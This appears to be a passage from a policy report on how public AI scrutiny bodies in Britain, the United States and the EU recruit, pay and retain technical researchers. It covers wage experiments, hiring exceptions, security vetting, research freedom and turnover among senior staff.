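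The higher wage attracted applicants who did better on the reasoning test and had earned roughly a fifth more in earlier jobs. They were no less motivated to serve the public. The wage also raised the acceptance rate among selected candidates from about 43% to 58%. The researchers estimated that a 1% rise in pay increases the number of people willing to take the job by about 2%.

That estimate doesn't apply to frontier researchers. Both wages were above what most people in those areas earned, so the experiment compared a good local offer with a better one. The same one-third rise would take the top of AISI's ordinary scale from £145,000 to about £193,000, still below every Anthropic salary in the earlier comparison. Motivation is also hard to measure with a job application questionnaire, because applicants can guess which answers the employer wants. The study didn't follow the agents to see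 how well they did the job.

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) did follow their recruits. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* they worked with the Zambian government when it created a new community health job in 2010. Posters presented the job as a way to gain skills and advance a career in 24 districts, and as a way to serve the community in another 24. The job and the pay were the same everywhere. The government hired just over 300 people.

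The career posters attracted applicants who were, on average, less concerned with helping others. This difference appeared only among the less able applicants, whom the selection panels rarely hired. The most able career-poster applicants were just as public-spirited as those who had answered the community posters. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more home visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas was about a quarter lower. Once in the job, all the recruits knew the same things about its pay and prospects, so the difference came from the kind of person each poster had attracted.

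The Zambian study is better evidence about job performance than the Mexican one, but it tested career prospects, not salary. Its result also depended on selection panels that could recognise ability. A public body with no frontier researchers of its own might struggle to tell an excellent applicant from one who only sounds convincing, and could then hire the weaker, less public-spirited applicants.

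Another difference is that the Zambian posters offered a career in the public health service, whereas the most lucrative next step for an AI tester is a job with a developer. An advert that promised to advance a tester's career might attract able people who were already considering that move. Neither experiment had a regulated company waiting to hire the recruits, so neither shows how higher pay would affect a scrutiny body's independence. Still, the results count against deliberately keeping salaries low to select for dedication, because the more attractive offer brought in abler people in both countries, and in Zambia those recruits did more for the public.

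### American proposals for AI pay

In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (America First Policy Institute, March 2026), Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood propose several ways to raise federal pay for AI specialists. They report that existing rules let an agency offer annual bonuses of up to 25% of salary and awards of up to $10,000. With approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, it can offer bonuses of 50% and awards of $25,000.

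These larger sums would not help somebody at the top of the ordinary scale, because total pay is limited to $250,600 (about £188,000). The highest salary on that scale was $195,200 in 2025. A 25% bonus would bring it to $244,000, and a $10,000 award on top of that would exceed the limit. Bonuses could help the US center recruit less senior researchers, but they would not bring its best-paid staff close to a developer's salary.

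Agencies can exceed the limit through "critical position pay", which OPM could extend to certain AI jobs. The SEC reported in 2002 that federal officials called it the "Nobel Laureate" provision, because a candidate practically had to be of that standard to qualify. At most a handful of people in the whole government received it then, and none worked at the SEC. OPM could apply a more generous test now, but it would have fewer staff to consider requests, because its workforce shrank by 35% between December 2024 and March 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

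Salvador and colleagues also suggest a new law that would let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay them above the regular range. The Pentagon already has a similar power for experts in general. For a small testing body, this is probably the most useful of the proposals, because 20 strong researchers would be a large addition to its staff. But the body would also need a bigger budget. Twenty people at the FDA's maximum of $400,000 would cost $8 million a year in salaries alone. That is at least 80% of the US center's own appropriation and about 30% of the $27 million that the White House has requested for 2027.

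The same proposal calls for Congress to provide $50 million for the US Tech Force, a programme intended to place groups of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. The money would cover a third of each person's salary, or $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. This would make technologists cheaper for agencies to employ but would not raise their pay.

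A developer could outbid any of these increases. A scale that reached $400,000, or about £300,000, would overlap with the salaries Anthropic has advertised for research jobs in London, but Salvador and colleagues cite median pay of more than $500,000, including shares, for software engineers at a leading AI company. A developer can also spend less than the scrutiny body because it only has to raise its offers to the people it wants. If a scrutiny body gives 100 testers a rise of £50,000, it spends £5 million a year. A developer that wants only five of them can cancel out the effect by adding £50,000 to each offer, which costs £250,000.

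This is a good argument against trying to match developers' pay, but a smaller rise can still change some people's decisions. For the mid-level researcher in the earlier comparison, the gap between AISI and Anthropic was about £170,000 a year. Someone willing to give up £120,000 a year to work in the public interest would turn AISI down at its current pay but accept if it paid £50,000 more. Someone willing to give up only £20,000 would refuse both offers. The return on a pay rise therefore depends on how many suitable researchers it would persuade to accept, and we can't get that number for AI from the SEC's or FDA's records.

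## How public bodies hire researchers quickly and why researchers accept

A public body can lose a researcher who would have accepted its salary if a developer makes an offer while the paperwork goes through. Governments hire slowly partly because they use open competition, which makes it harder for ministers and managers to give jobs to people they know. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each shortened the process for AI specialists, but all three still have requirements that developers don't have to meet.

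### Britain's exceptions to open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to appoint people on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when the government joins an employment initiative aimed at major employers. The Commission counted 60,544 appointments in the year to March 2025, of which 4,498 (about 7%) were exempt (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

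The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* sets out ten categories of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. For anyone paid less than the minimum of Pay Band 2, the director level of the senior civil service, departments can usually make exceptions on their own authority for up to two years (Civil Service Commission, 2024). At or above that minimum, they need the Commission's prior approval. The threshold applies to salary as well as grade, so a research engineer who manages nobody can need the same approval as a director. The allowance that AISI adds to make its offers more competitive can therefore delay their approval by raising pay above the threshold.

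The Commission's annual report gives the outcome of every request it considered in 2024–25.

| Request | Received | Approved in full | Approved in part | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment at or above Pay Band 2 | 126 | 114 | 12 | 0 |
| Extension of such an appointment | 49 | 41 | 6 | 2 |
| Second exception for the same person within 12 months, at lower pay | 53 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Appointment lasting more than two years, at lower pay | 233 | 216 | 13 | 4 |

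The Commission refused only 8 of 461 requests, and none of those for new appointments at the higher level. Departments may have held back their weaker cases, but a well-argued request for an AI researcher would very probably have succeeded. The main drawback of applying case by case was the delay.

### Class approvals at AISI

AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024, and the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what followed. AISI wanted people who were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Commission gives no source for that figure, which seems fast even for a technology company, since most people have to give their employer notice. It may be realistic for a researcher who is between jobs and whom several firms want to hire.

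AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", in which it agrees to a set number of exceptions for certain types of role before anyone knows who will fill them. AISI can then find a candidate, carry out the agreed assessments and make an offer without submitting a new case.

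The conditions cover the type of role and how AISI recruits for it. Candidates must go through technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI must report its appointments to the Commission, which monitors compliance. The first approval covered a small number of people. The Commission increased that number after AISI improved its processes and reporting, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals across government in 2024–25.

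The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names, job titles and contract lengths of people appointed this way at or above Pay Band 2. Its list for April to September 2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), has 33 entries, 15 of them for AISI. They include research engineers, a head of alignment, a head of testing and a chief information security officer. Six of the 15 have a notification date of 24 October, after the period ended, so the list shows the scale of the scheme better than its pace.

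All 15 AISI appointments were temporary and lasted 24 months. The other 18 people on the list were secondees with employers to return to, most of them lawyers at the competition regulator. AISI was the only organisation on the list that used class approvals to hire people outright. None of its appointments used the exception for highly specialist skills, which accounted for only five requests across government in 2024–25.

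Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The 15 appointments equal about one for every six technical staff, though some of the jobs may not count as technical. The total of 250 supports the view that The Star's lower figure left out other teams. It also raises the upper estimate for the US center's headcount from about 50 to about 80.

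The published list leaves out researchers whose pay was below the threshold, because AISI's parent department could appoint them without asking the Commission. The number of AISI researchers hired without a full open competition is therefore probably higher than the list suggests. DSIT's *Response* to an information request reports that the department made 13 appointments by exception in July 2024, but that number covers all the department's work and includes junior administrative grades.

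Class approvals seem to be a sensible compromise, although most of the evidence for them comes from the Commission, which designed them, and AISI, which benefits from them. The Commission's account omits AISI's average hiring times before and after the change, and the number of candidates who accepted because the process was faster. Another drawback is that a manager who can skip open competition may rely on former colleagues and their friends, and in frontier AI many of those people work for developers. The manager can check such a candidate's ability in technical interviews, but won't know who else would have applied.

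The scheme also postpones the decision about whether to keep someone. Keeping them beyond two years requires the Commission's approval, and making a temporary job permanent requires a merit-based process approved by the Commission. The Commission considered 39 cases for permanent conversion across government in 2024–25. In its review of exceptions, it had told departments to plan for succession, but by its follow-up, which began in December 2025, only about half had fully adopted its recommendations. An institute that hires 15 people on 24-month terms within a few months will have to decide whether to keep each of them at about the same time.

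### Interviews, nationality and vetting

A class approval shortens only one part of the process. The AI Security Institute asks technical applicants for a CV and a short written statement, then gives them one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test. Two to four interviews follow, including one with the institute's leadership. A candidate may face up to six assessments and interviews in total, which would be hard to fit into a week while working elsewhere. AISI can adapt the process to the person, but cutting much more would be unwise, because a tester who cannot do the work is a bigger problem for a scrutiny body than a vacancy.

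The AI Security Institute can also start recruiting before it has a vacancy. In October 2026, at least four of the eight listings on its jobs page were open calls for expressions of interest. These calls give it a pool of candidates to approach when money or a post becomes available.

Nationality rules restrict researchers less than other staff. AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles and sponsor their visas, although applications take time. Applicants for non-technical roles have to meet the normal civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or the right to settle in Britain. An American could therefore join AISI to test models but might be ineligible for a job writing policy based on the results.

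Security vetting is a more serious obstacle for researchers from abroad. Not every role needs it, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the United Kingdom, and the highest usually requires ten. Someone who moves from San Francisco for a 24-month appointment might become eligible for the lower levels only as the job ends. AISI can give that person unclassified research in the meantime, but would need someone else for work that depends on secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks.

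### Direct hiring in the United States

American federal agencies normally have to score and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets them skip both steps for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) reported that the federal personnel agency had extended this authority to certain AI jobs across the government and had also allowed temporary appointments outside the normal competitive system. Both measures came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

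CAISI used direct hiring to recruit specialists who would assess how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Every applicant who met the minimum qualifications would go straight to the hiring manager. But those qualifications included already holding a top-secret clearance with access to particularly sensitive intelligence (TS/SCI). Most people with that clearance have worked for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors, so most researchers at AI developers could not qualify. The requirement may have been necessary because the job involved immediate access to classified intelligence, but it removed much of the benefit of a simpler selection process.

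The center also required a degree in computer science, or another degree with at least 30 credit hours in mathematics, statistics and computer science. Applicants had to send transcripts, and anyone with a foreign degree needed an accredited organisation to confirm it was equivalent to an American degree. Some of the best people at finding software flaws taught themselves, and the center could not hire those without a qualifying degree. Anthropic could hire them for the London research job described earlier, because it accepted equivalent experience in place of a degree.

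New staff might also have to serve a trial year, after which their employment would end automatically unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. The center could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition, longer than AISI's 24 months. Even so, a researcher leaving a secure job would have reason to worry about the first year, especially after the recent cuts to the federal workforce.

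### Contract agents in Brussels

The EU AI Office hires from a pool of candidates who may wait many months for a vacancy. For the European Commission's latest call, which closed on 8 September 2026, candidates filled in a form and registered with the European Personnel Selection Office. The Commission keeps the forms in a database and searches it whenever a post becomes free. It may then invite the best matches to an interview and a computer-based multiple-choice test. Candidates must pass the test before they can start work.

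The 40 or so posts are spread over 2027, so none could have been filled by early December 2026, and a successful candidate could wait four to fifteen months after the deadline to start. If the unofficial estimate of 165 staff is right, filling all the posts would enlarge the Office by about a quarter, though not all the recruits would be technologists.

Candidates must be citizens of an EU country and speak two of its official languages, one of them thoroughly. These conditions exclude British, American, Canadian, Indian and Chinese researchers, who make up much of the field. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts was very small, and many moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. There is also informal pressure to balance nationalities within the staff, although András Baneth, a consultant on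 EU staffing, doubted that any written rule required it.

The Office nevertheless hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds, in March and July 2024. Early members of its safety unit came from Oxford, Google and AISI, for salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, according to recent adverts. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the whole Office had about 100 staff in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year. By the autumn it had more than 125 and wanted another 35, for a total of about 160. The unofficial figure for August 2026 suggests that it reached that target, possibly several months late.

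The AI Office still seems to have lost candidates because it hires slowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Transformer that some potential recruits had taken other jobs during the months-long hiring process. Uuk's institute wants a stronger AI Office and helps fund Transformer's publisher. Nobody has published a count of the candidates who withdrew, but his claim is plausible because people with these skills rarely have to wait months for work.

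AISI's faster growth could have causes other than its hiring rules. It also paid more, accepted almost all nationalities and was based in a city where many AI researchers already lived. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, so the two bodies compete for people already in public service as well as for those at developers.

### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The AI Office's most visible failure was in recruiting a lead scientific adviser, who guides its testing of general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that this job and head of the AI safety unit were the only two positions still vacant when the Office opened in mid-2024. The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*.

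In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the Commission was unlikely to already employ a scientist suited to the adviser role, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit everyone else because the adviser would influence hiring. Within three months of setting up its institute, Britain had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. That could be a modest team of ten people with five years each, but they could judge later applicants and give them a reason to join.

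The Commission advertised the adviser's job publicly in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. By May 2025 it had not chosen anyone. It wanted a European, though EU rules allow institutions to employ other nationals under certain conditions. Kroet recalls that in 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. French president Emmanuel Macron was among those who criticized the choice, and Scott Morton withdrew. After that, an official might well hesitate to recommend an American AI scientist, even if the rules permitted it.

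Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported in December 2025 that the job of leading the safety unit had gone to an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. The adviser's post was still empty. It later went to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, around the time the Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. If that timing is right, the post was filled about two years after the Office opened and more than a year and a half after the public advertisement closed.

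Abate studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous ones. This work is highly relevant to a body that must judge whether a developer's evidence is good enough. Abate's background differs from that of the former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers whom Britain and the United States recruited early on, so the Office may still need people who have trained very large models.

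### What attracts researchers besides pay

In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving describes the choice to join a public body from the point of view of a senior researcher whom developers wanted. Irving had worked on AI for ten years and led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024. He barely mentions money, apart from a joke that some things matter more than free lunches.

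One of Irving's reasons was that AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Companies were under constant pressure to put speed ahead of caution, even though most people in them meant well. A government institute could make the risks public and help companies and countries agree to be more careful. This reasoning supports working near policy rather than taking any government job, and it would be much weaker if ministers ignored the institute's findings.

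Irving also thought that one more senior person would make a bigger difference at AISI than at a developer. Very few experienced researchers were doing technical work connected with policy, and all but one of the many people Irving consulted thought AISI was the better choice. This argument can work well for a small public body, but it weakens as the body grows, because the tenth expert on a team usually adds less than the first.

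A third reason was personal. Safety research inside a company can make models safer and also help the company build more powerful ones sooner. Irving believed the benefits often outweighed that risk, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day", and joining AISI was a relief. A developer would find it hard to keep such a researcher by raising its offer, because the researcher objects to the effect of the work.

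The job also gave Irving responsibility from the start. While deciding whether to join, Irving asked what work there would be if other people were already testing models. Someone at AISI asked for Irving's own ideas, and Irving filled a whiteboard with topics. Irving later worked mostly on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough. Irving also attended an international AI summit in Seoul as part of the British delegation, an opportunity few company research jobs would offer.

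AISI published the essay to attract applicants, and it ends with an invitation to apply. Researchers who considered AISI but chose a developer have had no similar reason to explain themselves in public. Irving has also since left the institute. The essay is good evidence of what can persuade a senior researcher to join, but not of how many others would make the same choice.

AISI makes a broader version of the same offer on its careers page, promising early access to several developers' models, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish and freedom from product deadlines. Early access is unusually attractive because a researcher at one developer would not normally see a rival's unreleased model, whereas AISI's staff can compare several.

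Influence can also lead to a more senior job. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to AISI and advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 the government made Leung AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Few people can have careers like this, but an ambitious researcher may value the chance.

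### How much pay scientists give up for freedom

The best-known attempt to put a price on research freedom is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had received more than one job offer. Only some of the offers came from employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research.

Stern compared the job offers each scientist received and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 25% less. Comparing the salaries of different scientists can hide this difference. Suppose a star scientist can earn £90,000 in a job that allows publishing or £120,000 in one that forbids it, while a weaker scientist has offers of £60,000 and £80,000. Each would earn a quarter less in the job that allows publishing. But if the star takes the freer job and the weaker scientist takes the restricted one,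 freedom seems to come with £10,000 more pay.

The result appears only when comparing offers made to the same person, so it depends heavily on the method. The sample was also small and came from one field. Employers that allow publishing may differ in other ways that scientists like, such as better colleagues or more secure jobs, and some of the 25% could be due to those differences. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach raised another difficulty in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014). They asked doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want before taking a company job that barred them from publishing. The answers varied widely, and some students wanted nothing extra.

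This variation helps a small public body, which needs to attract only the people who care most about publishing. But a 25% discount would not be enough for AISI. In the earlier comparison by seniority, the midpoint of AISI's pay was 65% below Anthropic's for a mid-level researcher and 59% below it for a senior one. Even with a quarter taken off, the senior Anthropic salary of £305,000 would be about £229,000, which is £84,000 above the top of AISI's ordinary scale. Researchers who turn down such an offer must value freedom much more than Stern's biologists did, or have other reasons like Irving's. Some AISI recruits probably had no comparable offer to turn down.

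A public body can also lose these advantages even if salaries stay the same. AI researchers publish far less after moving to industry, so the right to publish should be one of the main attractions of a government job. The US center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. A candidate who wanted to publish would then have had little reason to choose it over a developer that paid more.

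## How long researchers stay and what makes them leave

Many researchers who take a public job for its freedom or influence do not plan to make a career of it. The Star reported that people had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work at AISI, and that some of them called the work a government "tour of duty". The phrase means a planned stay of one to three years in a public body, after which the researcher moves to a company, university or nonprofit.

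A short stay makes the pay gap easier to accept. By the earlier estimate, a senior researcher who chooses AISI over Anthropic would give up about £191,000 after tax over two years, and more than £950,000 over ten. Contracts already suit short stays, ranging from 24 months under AISI's class approvals to a maximum of six years at the EU AI Office.

### Turnover figures

It is hard to say how long researchers stay. In a parliamentary answer from 2024 or earlier, republished by the website Parallel Parliament, the British government said that 148 people had left the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology since the department's records began. That count covers the whole department, which was then AISI's parent, and AISI does not appear to have published its own. ABC News mentions departures from the US center but not how many. At least two people left the EU AI Office for AISI in 2025,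 but that is too little information to calculate a rate.

A low turnover rate at AISI in August 2025 might only mean that few people had reached the end of a two-year tour. AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. By August 2025 AISI had about 90 technical staff, so most of them had joined within the previous two years or so.

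### What short stays cost

Some simple arithmetic shows why the length of a stay matters. Suppose a researcher stays for T years, needs r years to become useful, and leaves a post that then stands empty for v years. The whole cycle lasts T + v years, and the post produces useful work for T − r of them. Its productive share is therefore:

(T − r) / (T + v)

If learning the job and refilling the post each take three months, r and v are both 0.25 years. A two-year stay then gives 1.75 divided by 2.25, or 78%. The table shows the results for other lengths of stay and for six-month delays. All the numbers are hypothetical.

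| Length of stay | Productive share with three-month delays | Productive share with six-month delays | Hires needed each year for 100 posts, with three-month delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 33% | 80 |
| 2 years | 78% | 60% | 44 |
| 3 years | 85% | 71% | 31 |
| 4 years | 88% | 78% | 24 |

Keeping people for two years instead of one adds 18 percentage points, but going from two years to four adds only 10. Delays in hiring and training matter about as much as length of stay. A two-year stay with six-month delays is no more productive than a one-year stay with three-month delays.

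The last column is more worrying for a body that recruits from a small pool. If everyone serves a two-year tour of duty, half the staff leave each year. That is almost three times the annual turnover among the SEC's attorneys in 2000, which was 17.5% even before the agency's pay reform.

Security vetting can greatly reduce the productive share of an appointment. Because of AISI's residence rules, a researcher from abroad who is hired for classified work can take about two years to become productive, which leaves no productive time in a two-year appointment.

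The formula also leaves out the time new staff take to become fully useful and the time their colleagues lose training them. It omits the loss of a departing tester's working relationships too, which matter a lot at AISI because it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A tester who has spent two years reporting weaknesses to the same engineers knows whom to call and how far to trust their answers, and an equally skilled successor would have to build that knowledge from scratch.

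Some of a researcher's work remains after they leave. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, describes a training course he developed there with a colleague. It has reached more than 400 civil servants, and others can keep teaching it.

New arrivals may also know more about current methods than the people they replace. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, told peers that 12 months amounted to three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. By that count, the knowledge of a researcher who left a developer four years ago is 12 generations old.

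This could reverse the case for longer stays. Suppose a researcher's usefulness starts at 100% and falls by 15 percentage points for each year in the job. With three-month delays, a two-year stay is worth 65% of full output and a four-year stay 60%. If usefulness falls by 5 points a year instead, the four-year stay is worth more, at 79% compared with 73% for the two-year stay.

How long a researcher should stay probably depends on what the body hired them to do. AISI's testers see unreleased models from several developers, so their knowledge of how models behave should stay fairly current. Their knowledge of how companies train those models will become outdated sooner, especially if The Star is right that developers do not share that knowledge with AISI. A body might therefore want its testers to stay for four years but accept two from someone hired for recent experience of training.

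### Departures from AISI

Several senior people have left AISI after about one tour of duty. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a government adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). In 2025 the founding director, Oliver Ilott, took a more senior job in the parent department. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By then Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was also advising the prime minister and could no longer give AISI full attention.

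In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed Beaumont, Leung and Geoffrey Irving among its leaders, along with a research director, Chris Summerfield, and its chair, Ian Hogarth. By the end of September Beaumont, Leung and Irving had all given up their posts.

Irving, AISI's chief scientist, left after a little over two years. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* gives family reasons and a move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. Irving called AISI a favourite job, planned to stay on as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to apply for the vacancy. The essay also says government friction at AISI had eased in many ways because good results had earned the institute more freedom. The account is useful because Irving knew AISI well, but someone still recruiting for a former employer is unlikely to dwell on its faults.

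The job had also changed. At first, Irving spent about 80% of the advisory work on safety cases. By the end, Irving spent 20% on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and the rest on work with most of AISI's other research teams. Irving enjoyed the variety and does not give it as a reason for leaving, but next took a job at a research organisation devoted to alignment.

When joining AISI, Irving expected to set technical research aside, believing that most of it fitted better inside the companies. Irving changed that view after two years there, and now thinks that safety teams at developers pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and that independent organisations can try others.

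The new organisation is a nonprofit that started in June as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and later became Resolution. Its founders include two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and Resolution says more researchers from the team are joining them. That team had run a £30 million alignment research programme. The turnover formula treats each post separately, but here a senior researcher's move helped draw away several colleagues who might otherwise have trained the replacements.

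Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to hire experienced researchers. It does not currently intend to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that this may worsen the shortage of experienced people. Irving recommends AISI to researchers early in their careers. If they take his advice and Resolution keeps to its plan, the British government could be paying to train Resolution's future recruits.

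AISI filled its top job quickly. In August it appointed Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell were writing to the prime minister as AISI's directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

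Leung stepped back at the end of September because of what the Cabinet Office called "personal circumstances". Leung now advises AISI and the government's AI Taskforce and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government had already chosen Ilott to lead the taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August.

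The government has kept some access to most of these people, since Ilott and Beaumont still work for it and Leung and Irving took advisory roles. This reduces the loss, but an adviser cannot do a chief scientist's job. The new directors have experience in policy, government and, in de Zoete's case, technology start-ups, but neither has a background in building frontier models. The August and September announcements did not name anyone to take over Irving's or Leung's technical post. Unless AISI has since found people of similar standing, it now relies more on its less senior researchers.

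### The US center in 2026

The US center lost its leaders much faster. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months and that his departure was confirmed on 20 July. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason.

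Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* that Raman would take over. In November, the head of NIST, the parent institute, was still filling in as director.

The formula gives a productive share of zero for a director who needs three months to learn the job and leaves after three months. That is too low for Fall, who had already run the Energy Department's Office of Science and may have learned faster. But three months is too short to recruit a team and see its first results, and a researcher considering the center in August would not have known who would be in charge when the job started.

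The center was also being left out of important decisions, according to 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models until the end of the month. The center is part of that department but did not play a central role. In July the White House set up a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate information about software vulnerabilities, and officials did not include the center among the agencies they named. Influence is one of the job's main attractions, and these exclusions weaken it, though they don't explain Fall's resignation.

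The center's halt in publishing also gives researchers a reason to leave early, because someone on a two-year tour needs published work to show the next employer. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Without dates or numbers for the staff departures, it is impossible to tell whether people left because of the halt.

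The two former officials who described the informal reporting line to the White House spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests the center is a tense place to work. Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

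Being close to political leaders can help a scrutiny body. Kahn expected AISI's move to the Cabinet Office to make de Zoete more influential than earlier directors. Much of AISI's work also becomes public, so outsiders would have some chance of noticing if ministers pressed it to soften a finding, whereas they would have very little chance with a body that publishes nothing.

### Which causes a body can change

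A scrutiny body has the most control over promotion, research time and management. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures in the British public sector can frustrate staff. AISI's pay scale has the same problem, since a Level 7 researcher on £145,000 has reached the top. A body could add a senior research grade that does not require managing people, but it would need the Treasury's agreement to pay more.

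Protecting research time costs less than raising salaries. In an advert from early 2026, the AI Security Institute promised freedom to pursue research ideas, five days a year for learning, and money for conferences and outside collaborations, according to a reposted copy. Such promises are harder to keep for senior people, because ministers and other teams want their advice. If the institute guaranteed them two days a week for research, it would get less of that advice but pay no extra salary.

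The survey of SEC staff after their pay reform suggested that higher pay cannot make up for poor management. A strong researcher who becomes a team leader may need training in how to run a team, or a deputy who already knows how.

A body has little control over family circumstances, changes of government and outside offers, but it can sometimes limit their effects. AISI, for example, kept Leung part-time when full-time work was no longer possible. Keeping Irving as a full-time employee in California would have been harder. According to its advert, AISI lets staff work from offices in several British cities but only occasionally from abroad, a reasonable limit for an institute that handles secret material.

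Outside offers also come from nonprofits. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though Resolution will not match the shares that developers offer. At the exchange rate used earlier, the grant is worth about £120 million, nearly twice AISI's annual budget. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit. Tom Reed, who mostly worked on pre-release model testing at AISI, moved to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours.

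These examples are not a fair sample, because people who join nonprofits often speak publicly about AI safety, while those who go to developers may have less reason or freedom to discuss their old jobs. Still, nonprofits are hard for a public body to compete with because they too can offer useful work, independence from the companies and the right to publish. A researcher who turned down Anthropic for those reasons might well leave AISI for Resolution, even for a fraction of a developer's pay.

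### Fixed terms, alumni networks and returners

A fixed term gives the body time to find a successor. If a replacement starts on the day a two-year researcher leaves, the share of time a trained researcher fills the post rises from 78% to 87.5%, almost as high as for a four-year stay followed by a gap. If the replacement starts three months early, the post always has a trained researcher, but the body pays two salaries for three months in every 21, which adds about 14% to the cost of the post. AISI's class approvals should make timely replacement easier.

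A fixed term can push out researchers who would have stayed, and it doesn't stop others from leaving early. It also encourages staff to look for their next job while they are still testing the companies that might hire them. A renewable two-year contract seems better than a strict limit, provided the body decides on renewal about a year in, before the researcher has accepted another offer.

Alumni networks are inexpensive, and AISI has the beginnings of one. Irving offered to talk to potential applicants, and Wallich now mentors AI safety researchers in Britain and the United States. Former staff can recommend good candidates and explain what the work is like. But they lose access to unreleased models and classified results when they leave, so their technical advice will become outdated. Alumni contacts can also help current staff to leave, as happened when Irving's new organisation recruited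 from AISI's alignment team.

De Zoete is the clearest case of someone coming back. He helped conceive AISI in 2023 while working for Rishi Sunak, then left government and held a part-time AI policy fellowship affiliated with the University of Oxford before returning to run the institute. His return is encouraging, but he was a policy adviser, so it is weak evidence of whether a researcher would give up a developer's salary a second time.

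Such a returner would be especially valuable because they would know both how the institute works and how a company has recently trained its models. They would also settle in faster. If a former tester became useful after one month instead of three, a one-year second tour would have a productive share of 73%, compared with 60% for a newcomer. A body could encourage people to return by agreeing a grade in advance and, where the rules allow, keeping their security clearance active. It would still have to deal with any company shares the researcher had acquired in the meantime.

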